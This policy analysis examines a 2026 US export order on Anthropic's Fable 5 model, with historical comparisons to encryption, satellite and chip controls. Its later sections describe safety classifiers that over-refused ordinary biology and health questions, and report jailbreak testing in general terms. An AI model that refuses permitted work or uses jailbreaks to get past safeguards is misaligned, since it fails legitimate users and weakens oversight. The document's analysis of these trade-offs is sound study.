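In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that a restriction would preserve even the American lead. They cite the research group MacroPolo's finding that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and add that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a rule against foreign nationals would lock most of these laboratories' engineers out of their own models. This overstates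 the effect, because many foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents, who would keep their access. Still, a laboratory that lost even a tenth of its engineers would probably develop its next model more slowly.

### Measures that disagree

Whether America dominates the AI market depends on the measure. Chinese models lead by tokens processed on OpenRouter. The National Law Review put their share at roughly 61 per cent in mid-2026, and JDN found it was close to two-thirds in July. More recent weekly counts come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and from Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

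| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models (trillions) | American models (trillions) | Chinese share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 50% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53% |

Together, the Chinese and American counts leave out more than a third of the tokens each week. Models from other countries are much too small to account for the rest (France's Mistral had 0.6 per cent of the year's volume in JDN's analysis), so the counts apparently cover only the most popular models. The percentages are therefore minimums, and they do not show that the Chinese share has fallen since July.

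The measured Chinese share depends heavily on what is counted. In February, the Ukrainian site ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026) reported a Chinese share of 61 per cent among the ten most popular models on OpenRouter, but the same tokens were about 44 per cent of the platform's total. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives a share of over 30 per cent for every week from 8 February, while Global Times gives 6 to 13 per cent for the month, and both cite the broadcaster CNBC.

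OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global notes that its data exclude traffic through developers' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms, companies' own servers, and consumer apps and websites. OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter, and JDN says this is probably because most of OpenAI's customers go to it directly.

Tokens also differ in price. In February, ITC.ua listed MiniMax M2.5, then the most popular model on the platform, at $1.10 per million tokens generated, and Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. If customers generated 61 million tokens with MiniMax M2.5 and 39 million with Claude Opus 4.6, they would pay MiniMax about $67 and Anthropic $975. The American company would have 39 per cent of the tokens and 94 per cent of the revenue.

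Actual revenue is just as lopsided. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion on 31 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, and OpenAI's was about $40 billion in August. The Information put MiniMax's annual recurring revenue at $800 million in August. It put DeepSeek's revenue at only $70 million as of July, although DeepSeek was processing around a fifth of all the tokens on OpenRouter. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other companies can run its models and keep the revenue.

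Run rates also need some care. EconoTimes explains that Anthropic scales 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions up to a year. Nobody outside the company has verified the underlying data. Leaked figures can be even less reliable. In September, Financial Express' *Anthropic's annualised revenue tops $100 billion ahead of possible November IPO* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report of a run rate above $100 billion, but Anthropic's filing gives about $71 billion for the end of that month.

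Downloads are the weakest measure of use, because one downloaded copy can serve many people or none, and automated systems may download the same model many times. Derivative models are better evidence of influence, since someone has done work on each one, but they bring Alibaba no direct income.

The measures can differ even within one company. Nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), but foreign customers provided a little over a third of that year's revenue. A ban on foreign users would therefore remove most of Claude's consumer use but a minority of its revenue.

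Revenue matters most if the goal is for American companies to finance the next generation of models, and the United States is far ahead in revenue. Officials have more reason to worry about Qwen if they want other countries to build on American technology, as President Trump's July 2025 order proposes.

### Reactions to the June order

Competitors began advertising their independence from Washington almost immediately. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, and promoted it as a model any company could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, based on Qwen, a day later. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" from its Fugu Ultra model. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

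Graylin and Rosenwasser, who collected these examples, argue that the timing of the first three was no coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes months to train, so Z.ai must have had it nearly ready before the order. The advertisements are good evidence that rivals thought foreign customers were worried, but they don't show that anyone switched.

At the G7 summit in Evian, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would themselves suffer if the US government could "turn off the switch" overnight. According to Euronext, he argued that nobody would buy American AI in those conditions. Newsday (2026) reported that he also forcefully urged the United States to share its most advanced models.

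Macron wanted more American AI on safer terms, and it is hard to read his threat as a plan to abandon it. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes him exploring with other leaders and AI executives how to get the models to Europe through "trusted partners". Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Fortune (2026) that Macron was playing China off against the United States to gain leverage. His threat would have carried little weight if Europe had had no alternative.

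Froman thinks other countries may accept weaker models to avoid dependence on Washington. But they would find it hard to avoid relying on either the United States or China. The National Law Review reports that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. A country that gives up American models will often end up with Chinese ones, or with a national model built on them.

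American industry groups objected mainly to the unpredictability. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association told Axios that the order had "a flavor of picking winners and losers". Others in the industry warned that restricting one company's model could affect everyone who sells products combined with it. This matters for the exports program because the rest of a package may be of little use to the buyer if the government withdraws the model.

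Hoefer saw less damage to the program than Dean Ball did, because companies that joined would still get its benefits and might avoid Anthropic's problems.

Applications were due on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the order. The 78 applications received suggest that the dispute did not deter American sellers, although nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The count provides no evidence about foreign buyers, who would be harmed by a cut-off.

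### Whether customers switched because of the order

Some companies have moved to Chinese models. The best-documented case is Lindy, a start-up that shifted all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive told CNBC that the move saved millions, according to The Decoder. He gave price as the reason and did not mention export controls.

Public procurement provides little more evidence. France's domestic intelligence agency decided to replace Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, but the order did not apply to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Nobody appears to have published a survey comparing foreign buyers' choices before and after June.

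Use of Chinese models began rising before the order, so the order could not have started the rise. Chinese models averaged 11 per cent of OpenRouter traffic in 2025. JDN dates their lasting lead from about 19 March 2026, almost three months before Lutnick's letter, and attributes it to a series of strong, inexpensive releases. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, quoted by ITC.ua, said that much of the demand came from American companies running AI agents. A rule against foreigners affected those companies less, although the June shutdown interrupted their access too.

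The order could still have accelerated an existing trend. The Chinese share rose further in July, but DeepSeek had released V4 at the end of April and Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June. The quality and price of these models alone could explain the rise, and the published totals do not separate customers who wanted a lower price from customers who were worried about US government action.

Anthropic's results look like evidence in the other direction. Its run rate grew by at least 38 per cent, from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion by the end of July, a period that includes the shutdown. At the end of September it had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives its net revenue retention as roughly 900 per cent, which means that existing customers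 as a group were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

These figures rule out a mass exit of customers, but not a smaller one. Without the order, the run rate might have grown by 45 per cent to $68 billion, and the $3 billion shortfall would not appear in any account. The retention figure is an average over all customers, so very fast growth in a few can outweigh the loss of many. None of these totals separates foreign customers from American ones.

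Anthropic's revenue growth slowed over the summer, from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, according to Sacra, which analyses private companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, possibly the season, and problems with data retention on Fable. It does not mention the export order. Anthropic keeps the Fable data to catch misuse, so its safeguards may have lost it some sales.

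The run rate then rose by $10 billion in October, the month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Fear may have kept some customers away, but the new, better model evidently attracted enough spending to outweigh any loss.

FutureSearch tried to isolate the order's effect by running its forecasts for Anthropic before and after it. The median forecast for the run rate in May 2027 was $93 billion both times. The pessimistic forecast for the company's market value 90 days after its stock-market listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after Lutnick withdrew the order. By these forecasts, the order made a very bad outcome more likely without changing the most likely one. They are a single forecaster's judgement, and they concern investors more than foreign customers.

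Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and harm its reputation with customers. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and this one lists 88, so the warning is weak evidence that customers had left.

A long-run effect could still appear, for two reasons. Governments and large companies often plan their systems years ahead, so a ministry's decision in June 2026 to avoid American models might not affect revenue until 2028. Customers had also used Fable 5 for only three days before it was cut off, so few had probably come to depend on it. Losing a model that foreign hospitals and banks had relied on for two years would harm them far more, and they might respond very differently.

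The clearest test would compare spending by Anthropic's foreign and American customers each quarter. Both groups lost Fable 5 in June, but only foreign customers have reason to fear another order based on nationality. If spending by both groups had been growing at similar rates before June and foreign spending then fell behind, the order would be a likely cause, especially if other American developers saw a similar gap. Anthropic would have the sales records for this comparison, and because it is a listed company, investors may press it to publish more of them.

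## What earlier controls on encryption, satellites and chips did to security and sales

The June 2026 order lasted only 18 days, too short to learn what a long restriction does to adversaries or customers. The US government has restricted other commercial technologies for much longer. It limited exports of encryption software through the 1990s, kept commercial satellites under weapons rules from 1999 to 2014, and has controlled AI chips since October 2022. Each time, officials wanted to keep useful technology from foreign adversaries, and American companies warned that foreign rivals would take their customers.

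### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, which is a long secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so the protection depends heavily on the key's length in binary digits, or bits:

number of possible keys = 2^(length in bits)

The US government treated most encryption as a munition until the end of 1996. From 1992 it quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, while Americans could buy programs with 128-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would have taken 12 seconds, and trying every 128-bit key more than 100 billion billion years.

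Officials controlled encryption exports to protect American eavesdropping, which is easier when foreign governments, armies and criminals use encryption that the National Security Agency can break. Outsiders cannot measure the benefit, because the agency keeps its successes secret. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published the main independent study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, in 1996. It concluded that the controls had helped delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, and recommended relaxing them in stages without abolishing them.

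The Council also found that the controls often left Americans with weak encryption, because many software companies preferred to sell one version worldwide. In 2015, after the controls had ended, researchers showed that an attacker could still make many websites and browsers fall back on export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

Foreign companies could write their own encryption programs without copying American ones, because the mathematics was in published papers. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of the products used strong methods. Brokat, a German company, sold banks software that added strong encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. American programs also reached other countries. The export rules did not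 cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular American encryption program, and rebuilt it.

A long list of foreign products doesn't show that many people used them. Most people abroad probably used whatever encryption came with their American browser or office software. Controls meant for spies and criminals could therefore weaken ordinary users' encryption, while anyone determined to hide something could buy or download a stronger product.

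The effect on sales is even less certain. The National Research Council thought that the controls affected a market of at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but had little confidence in any estimate. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast losses of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. American companies continued to lead the world software market, and their business grew despite any losses.

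In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world, after one review of each product. Foreign competition was one reason for the change. Online commerce also needed strong encryption, the industry lobbied hard, and the government was fighting lawsuits over whether computer code counts as protected speech.

### Commercial satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after lift-off. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, took part in inquiries into Chinese launch failures. A House select committee later found that they had given advice without the necessary licences, and that this advice could help China build better missiles as well as rockets. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's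 export rules to the State Department's munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), from March 1999.

Under ITAR, an American manufacturer needed permission even to discuss many technical details with a foreign customer. The rules also applied to a European satellite with a single controlled American part, and the United States would not approve its launch from China.

The new satellite export rules kept Chinese rockets out of much of the commercial launch market, because most satellites contained American parts. Long March rockets still flew 75 successful missions in a row between late 1996 and 2009. Their reliability began to improve before the law changed, and advice from American engineers may have contributed. The rules came too late to withhold what those engineers had already told their Chinese clients.

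A European substitute took about six years to appear. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite that it advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning that it contained no controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several from 2005. But the company had difficulty avoiding American components, and the claim turned out to be doubtful. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle State Department charges over unlicensed exports, and Thales Alenia Space, which had bought parts from Aeroflex, gave up the product line.

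American satellite manufacturers lost a good deal of the world market, although estimates depend on what is counted. In one widely quoted series, their share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from about 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent by 2008. In a BIS survey published in 2014, American space companies estimated that export controls had cost them between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012.

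Critics of ITAR blamed it for most of the decline and could cite foreign buyers who complained about slow licences. Defenders pointed to the telecoms bust of 2001, which cut satellite orders, and to European manufacturers, which had government support and had grown stronger through mergers. All of this happened within a few years of the new rules, so the fall in market share alone doesn't show how much ITAR contributed. Companies in the BIS survey estimated the losses at no more than $500 million a year across the whole space industry. That looks rather small beside the reported fall in share, even though the companies had every reason to blame the government. American companies very probably lost some sales because of ITAR, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the decline.

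In 2012 the Defense and State departments concluded that most communications satellites could return to the Commerce Department's rules without harming national security. Congress changed the law in January 2013, and the main transfer took effect in November 2014. The change kept the ban on exports to China, the original concern, and eased sales to everyone else.

### Chips and China's computing power

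In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It wanted to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for training and running frontier models, which could have military uses. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, made slower versions for China, and BIS tightened the rules a year after the first restrictions to cover them.

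Washington has since changed its policy several times. It required a licence for one of Nvidia's slower chips, the H20, in April 2025 and approved sales that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

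There is good evidence that the controls leave Chinese companies short of computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The companies would be unlikely to have sought so many American chips if they had enough good domestic ones.

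Chinese laboratories have also made an effort to use American chips outside China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that supports tighter controls, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up about a fifth of China's total supply and a third of the supply suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The builders of the model behind these estimates call them "illustrative, not gospel", and in April ChinaTalk had put the rented share of the total at more than a third.

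Defenders and critics of the controls agree that Chinese developers are short of chips but disagree about how much this matters. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that favours strict controls, argues that Chinese developers release capable systems later and at higher cost, as intended. It sees smuggling as a sign that the controls work, because black-market chips arrive in small, irregular batches at high prices. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), however, argues that developers can make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did. Cremean's legal analysis, *AI Export Controls* (2025), similarly argues that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even if officials apply them efficiently.

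High prices suggest that chips are scarce, but some of the irregular supply is no longer small. Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation in the United States, has bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek's success doesn't settle whether the controls work, because the company might have built an even better model with more chips. The current capability lag of roughly four to eight months is compatible with both arguments, because nobody can observe how long it would have been without the controls.

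### Huawei's growth and Nvidia's sales

Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly under the controls. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and had 34 per cent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28 per cent. Four other Chinese suppliers each held 3 to 7 per cent, and nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

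These figures are chip counts, and a Huawei chip is generally less powerful than one of Nvidia's best. FDD argues that Chinese companies therefore need more chips, more electricity and larger data centres to get the same result. It also points out that Beijing has financed its chip industry since 2014, long before the controls, so the controls did not start the drive for self-sufficiency. They may still have strengthened it, because a Chinese company that could buy any Nvidia chip it wanted would have less reason to settle for Huawei's.

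Beijing's decisions further complicate the question. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200 chips that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, mostly or entirely from data-centre chips of the H200's generation, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. The United States would have permitted at least some of the sales Nvidia lost in 2026. FDD had predicted that Beijing would not let its companies become dependent on American chips even if Washington relaxed the rules.

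Nvidia's accounts show how its business in China changed. The first two columns of figures below come from its annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

| Nvidia's financial year | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| To January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
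| To January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Sales to Chinese customers doubled in the second year, even though the tightened rules were in force throughout, then fell by about a fifth in the third. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that Nvidia now assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the shipping destination, as before. A sale to ByteDance for a data centre in Malaysia therefore counts as Chinese. The totals also include products other than AI chips.

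Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the controls had forced the company to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. That is twice the most Nvidia earned from Chinese customers in any year shown, so the figure is an estimate of what the market might have become. Meanwhile, Nvidia's total revenue more than tripled. Demand exceeded supply, and Nvidia could sell elsewhere many of the chips it did not sell to China. In the quarter to October 2026, it took in $107.6 billion from data centres, about 2 per cent of it from the licensed Chinese sales. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected total revenue of $130 billion the following quarter, with no data-centre chip sales to China.

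Nvidia lost most of its position in China because of the controls and Beijing's response, but this has not visibly slowed the company. That could change if supply catches up with demand or if Huawei becomes a serious competitor in other countries.

### The rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. BIS tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November and also removed the old control on model weights. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

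BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The aggregate is the sum over all the chips:

aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of each chip

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, exceed the limit, as do 334 of the newer B200s, each with a TPP of 36,000. It adds that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice that limit in a year without a licence. The new limit is less than a thousandth of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent for frontier work. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites that work as one.

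Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers computing power used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

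The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt only if monthly reports are filed. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made abroad.

ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, it would delay China's frontier computing supply by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. To cause the six-month delay in the article's title, the rule would therefore have to stop roughly half. This estimate is for chips, and ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in models because Chinese developers can learn from American ones.

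Several gaps could weaken the rule. Its text doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company might rent them in Virginia. Data centres need no licence for computing power used only to rank or recommend products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement, and an operator might disguise other work as this. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge, because BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not an export. WilmerHale notes that the bureau credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule when it announced it, which suggests disagreement within the government.

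Forecasts of the commercial cost vary widely. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10 to 14 per cent of what the company would earn at its October rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders. If she is right, Nvidia will at first sell as many chips as before, but to different buyers.

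### How a hosted AI model compares

A hosted model has something in common with each of the older goods, and the differences decide which lessons apply.

| | Ease of copying | Speed of substitution | Ability to revoke access | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Very easy | Foreign products already on sale | None after delivery | Hundreds of products in 35 foreign countries |
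| Satellites | Very hard | About six years for a European alternative | Little after delivery | A few large manufacturers |
| AI chips | Very hard | Still incomplete after four years | Legal only; the chips stay where they are | American companies dominant |
| Hosted AI model | Hard while the weights are secure | Roughly four to eight months | Immediate | A few at the frontier, more a few months behind |

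The record on encryption applies most directly to open-weight models, which anyone can copy as easily as the volunteers in Europe copied PGP, and to American models that a foreign developer has already matched. Fable 5 was different in June 2026, because Anthropic could cut off every user in a day, which no exporter of encryption could do.

Hardware is much harder to withdraw than account access, as the chip rule shows. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new licence if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers. The chips keep working even if the owner ignores this requirement. An AI developer that can close a suspicious account avoids the choice satellite exporters faced between refusing a sale and permanently losing control of the product.

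One lesson from encryption does apply to hosted models. Companies find it hard to maintain separate versions of a mass-market product for Americans and foreigners. As a result, many Americans got weaker encryption in the 1990s and lost access to Fable 5 altogether in June 2026.

The satellite case suggests that AI customers may also try to avoid American rules. Alcatel's "ITAR-free" label and the Japanese laboratory Sakana's promise of AI without export-control risk both appeal to customers' fear of those rules. But customers could leave hosted American models much faster than they left American satellites, and also return faster, because a satellite manufacturer needs years to design out American parts. The larger danger is a rule that nobody removes. Congress took almost 14 years to reverse its decision on satellites, while Lutnick needed only a letter to end the order on Anthropic.

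Chip controls have had more effect because so few companies can make the chips. American companies accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 per cent, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A restriction on one American model lacks this advantage because customers can switch to other developers in the United States or China. Nvidia's strong sales are also a poor guide to what Anthropic would lose. Nvidia could sell its scarce chips to someone else, but a model developer has to find other customers for computing power it has already agreed to buy.

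Chip controls can still make a restriction on models last longer, because a foreign laboratory with fewer chips should need more time to match the American model. Anyone who steals a model's weights also needs many chips to serve a large number of users. American Action Forum similarly concludes that the Cold War controls, which the United States and its allies ran through a joint committee, delayed their adversaries in acquiring technology but did not stop them.

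Such a delay matters much more to a government or large company than to one person seeking advice on a pathogen, who needs only a few hours on rented chips. The three older controls mainly targeted foreign states, and none tested whether a restriction could stop a small group from carrying out a biological attack.

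## Narrower restrictions on who may use a model and for what

Older export controls restricted buyers mainly by country. The developer of a hosted AI model can set narrower restrictions by refusing dangerous requests from everyone and reserving the riskiest functions for people it has vetted. Suppliers can also watch for orders of materials an attacker would need.

### How a safeguarded public version works

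Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model, and Fable 5 is the public version. It relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. Anthropic launched it with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request or answer, the user gets a notice and an answer from a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data.

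Anthropic sorts cyber requests by how likely they are to do harm. Ordinary programming is benign, and a request to build a chain of software exploits is plainly harmful. Other requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities, are ambiguous because attackers and defenders both make them. An ideal classifier would block only the harmful and ambiguous requests. Real classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably benign. It made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

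A wide margin catches dangerous requests that look safer than they are. It also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, because a jailbreak that fools the classifier only slightly gets the user answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

The margin blocks many honest requests for each dangerous one it stops, because dangerous requests are rare. In an invented example, users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A narrow filter stops 90 of the dangerous requests and 1 per cent of the honest ones, or about 10,000. A wider filter stops 99 of the dangerous requests and 10 per cent of the honest ones, or about 100,000. The wider filter stops nine more dangerous requests but also refuses about 90,000 more honest ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine could lead to an epidemic, but it is not if an open-weight model would have answered all nine.

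### What the filters cost biologists

At launch, Fable 5 passed nearly every biology question to the weaker model. An anonymous biologist protested in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that the filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. He also objected that outsiders could not inspect the private tests Anthropic used to judge its models dangerous. He found apparent errors in a biology benchmark that the company did share, including mouse genes supplied with a question about a human organ.

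He admitted that he had not checked every question and might be wrong about some. A carelessly made public benchmark also doesn't prove that the private tests were made carelessly. Anthropic largely agreed with him about the filters. It had expected them to frustrate honest users, but chose them because building more precise filters first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's restrictions on biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that these questions triggered the weaker model about 85 per cent less often. Anthropic had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Patients could ask about laboratory results and symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

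The 85 per cent is Anthropic's own figure, and it measures only one side of the trade-off. The company said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not give the share of dangerous requests that the classifier missed. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from sorting requests more accurately and how much from accepting more risk.

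Professional biologists gained little. Fable 5 still sends requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional research and drug development. Later in August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered credits of up to $50,000 per research project, but biologists and chemists could spend them only on Opus-class models.

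Better classifiers may not solve this, because an honest request can be identical to a dangerous one. Scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier can learn to tell a patient from a virologist, but a dishonest virologist can ask the same question as an honest one, in the same words. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know something about the person asking.

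### What the filters cost cyber defenders

AI Village, a group that has run public tests of AI safeguards at the hacker conference DEF CON, helped draft an open letter against the June order. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* points out that defenders also need to inspect code for flaws, and that attackers now exploit newly reported flaws sooner than they used to. Many independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding tools to keep up, and many of them are not American citizens. AI Village was protesting the loss of both models, but a filter that blocks searches for vulnerabilities harms the same people to a lesser degree.

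The filter that Anthropic added at the end of June made their work somewhat harder, but two months later the company announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the next version of the public model could search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session. Part of that drop came from the new permission rather than from greater accuracy. The model still hands over penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's consent.

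So in September any subscriber could openly ask for most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get in June, though not the exploit. Officials announced no second order. Either they had become less worried about vulnerability searches, or such searches had never been their main concern.

### Sales and failures of the public version

A safeguarded version of a model keeps most of the market. Ordinary users lose some performance, which Anthropic measured by running benchmarks on both versions of the same model. On a programming test, the full model, Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9 per cent and the safeguarded version, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8. On a scientific research test two months later, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6. The losses fall mostly on customers in drug development and security, some of whom would probably pay well for the full model.

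The 30-day data retention also loses sales, because some companies refuse to leave their data with a supplier. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. This is sensible for a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it is a weak safeguard when the customer itself might misuse the model.

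The filters fail when someone finds a good enough jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by launch, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch the remaining jailbreaks before anyone uses them at scale.

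Monitoring works better against cyberattacks than against biological ones, since an intruder usually needs a long series of requests. A would-be biological attacker might need fewer answers, and the company can't take them back. But he would still have practical work to do, and the police could act on a warning during that time.

Developers seem to find suspicious cases this way. In September, Anthropic said it had found examples in which its systems could have contributed to developing biological weapons, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Some were sceptical of the claim. Anthropic's usage policy lets it warn, limit or suspend a user it suspects, although a blocked request alone does not count as a violation.

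Passing a request to another model protects the public only if that model is less capable. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page Anthropic published in November, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a protein-design test and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards off. The public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards that keep users from getting all of that ability. Anthropic has to rely on them, because the gap between the models is so small that switching to Opus would otherwise withhold little.

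### Tiered access

Tiered access gives people different versions or functions of a model according to who they are and what they need. Anthropic's tiered access began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026).

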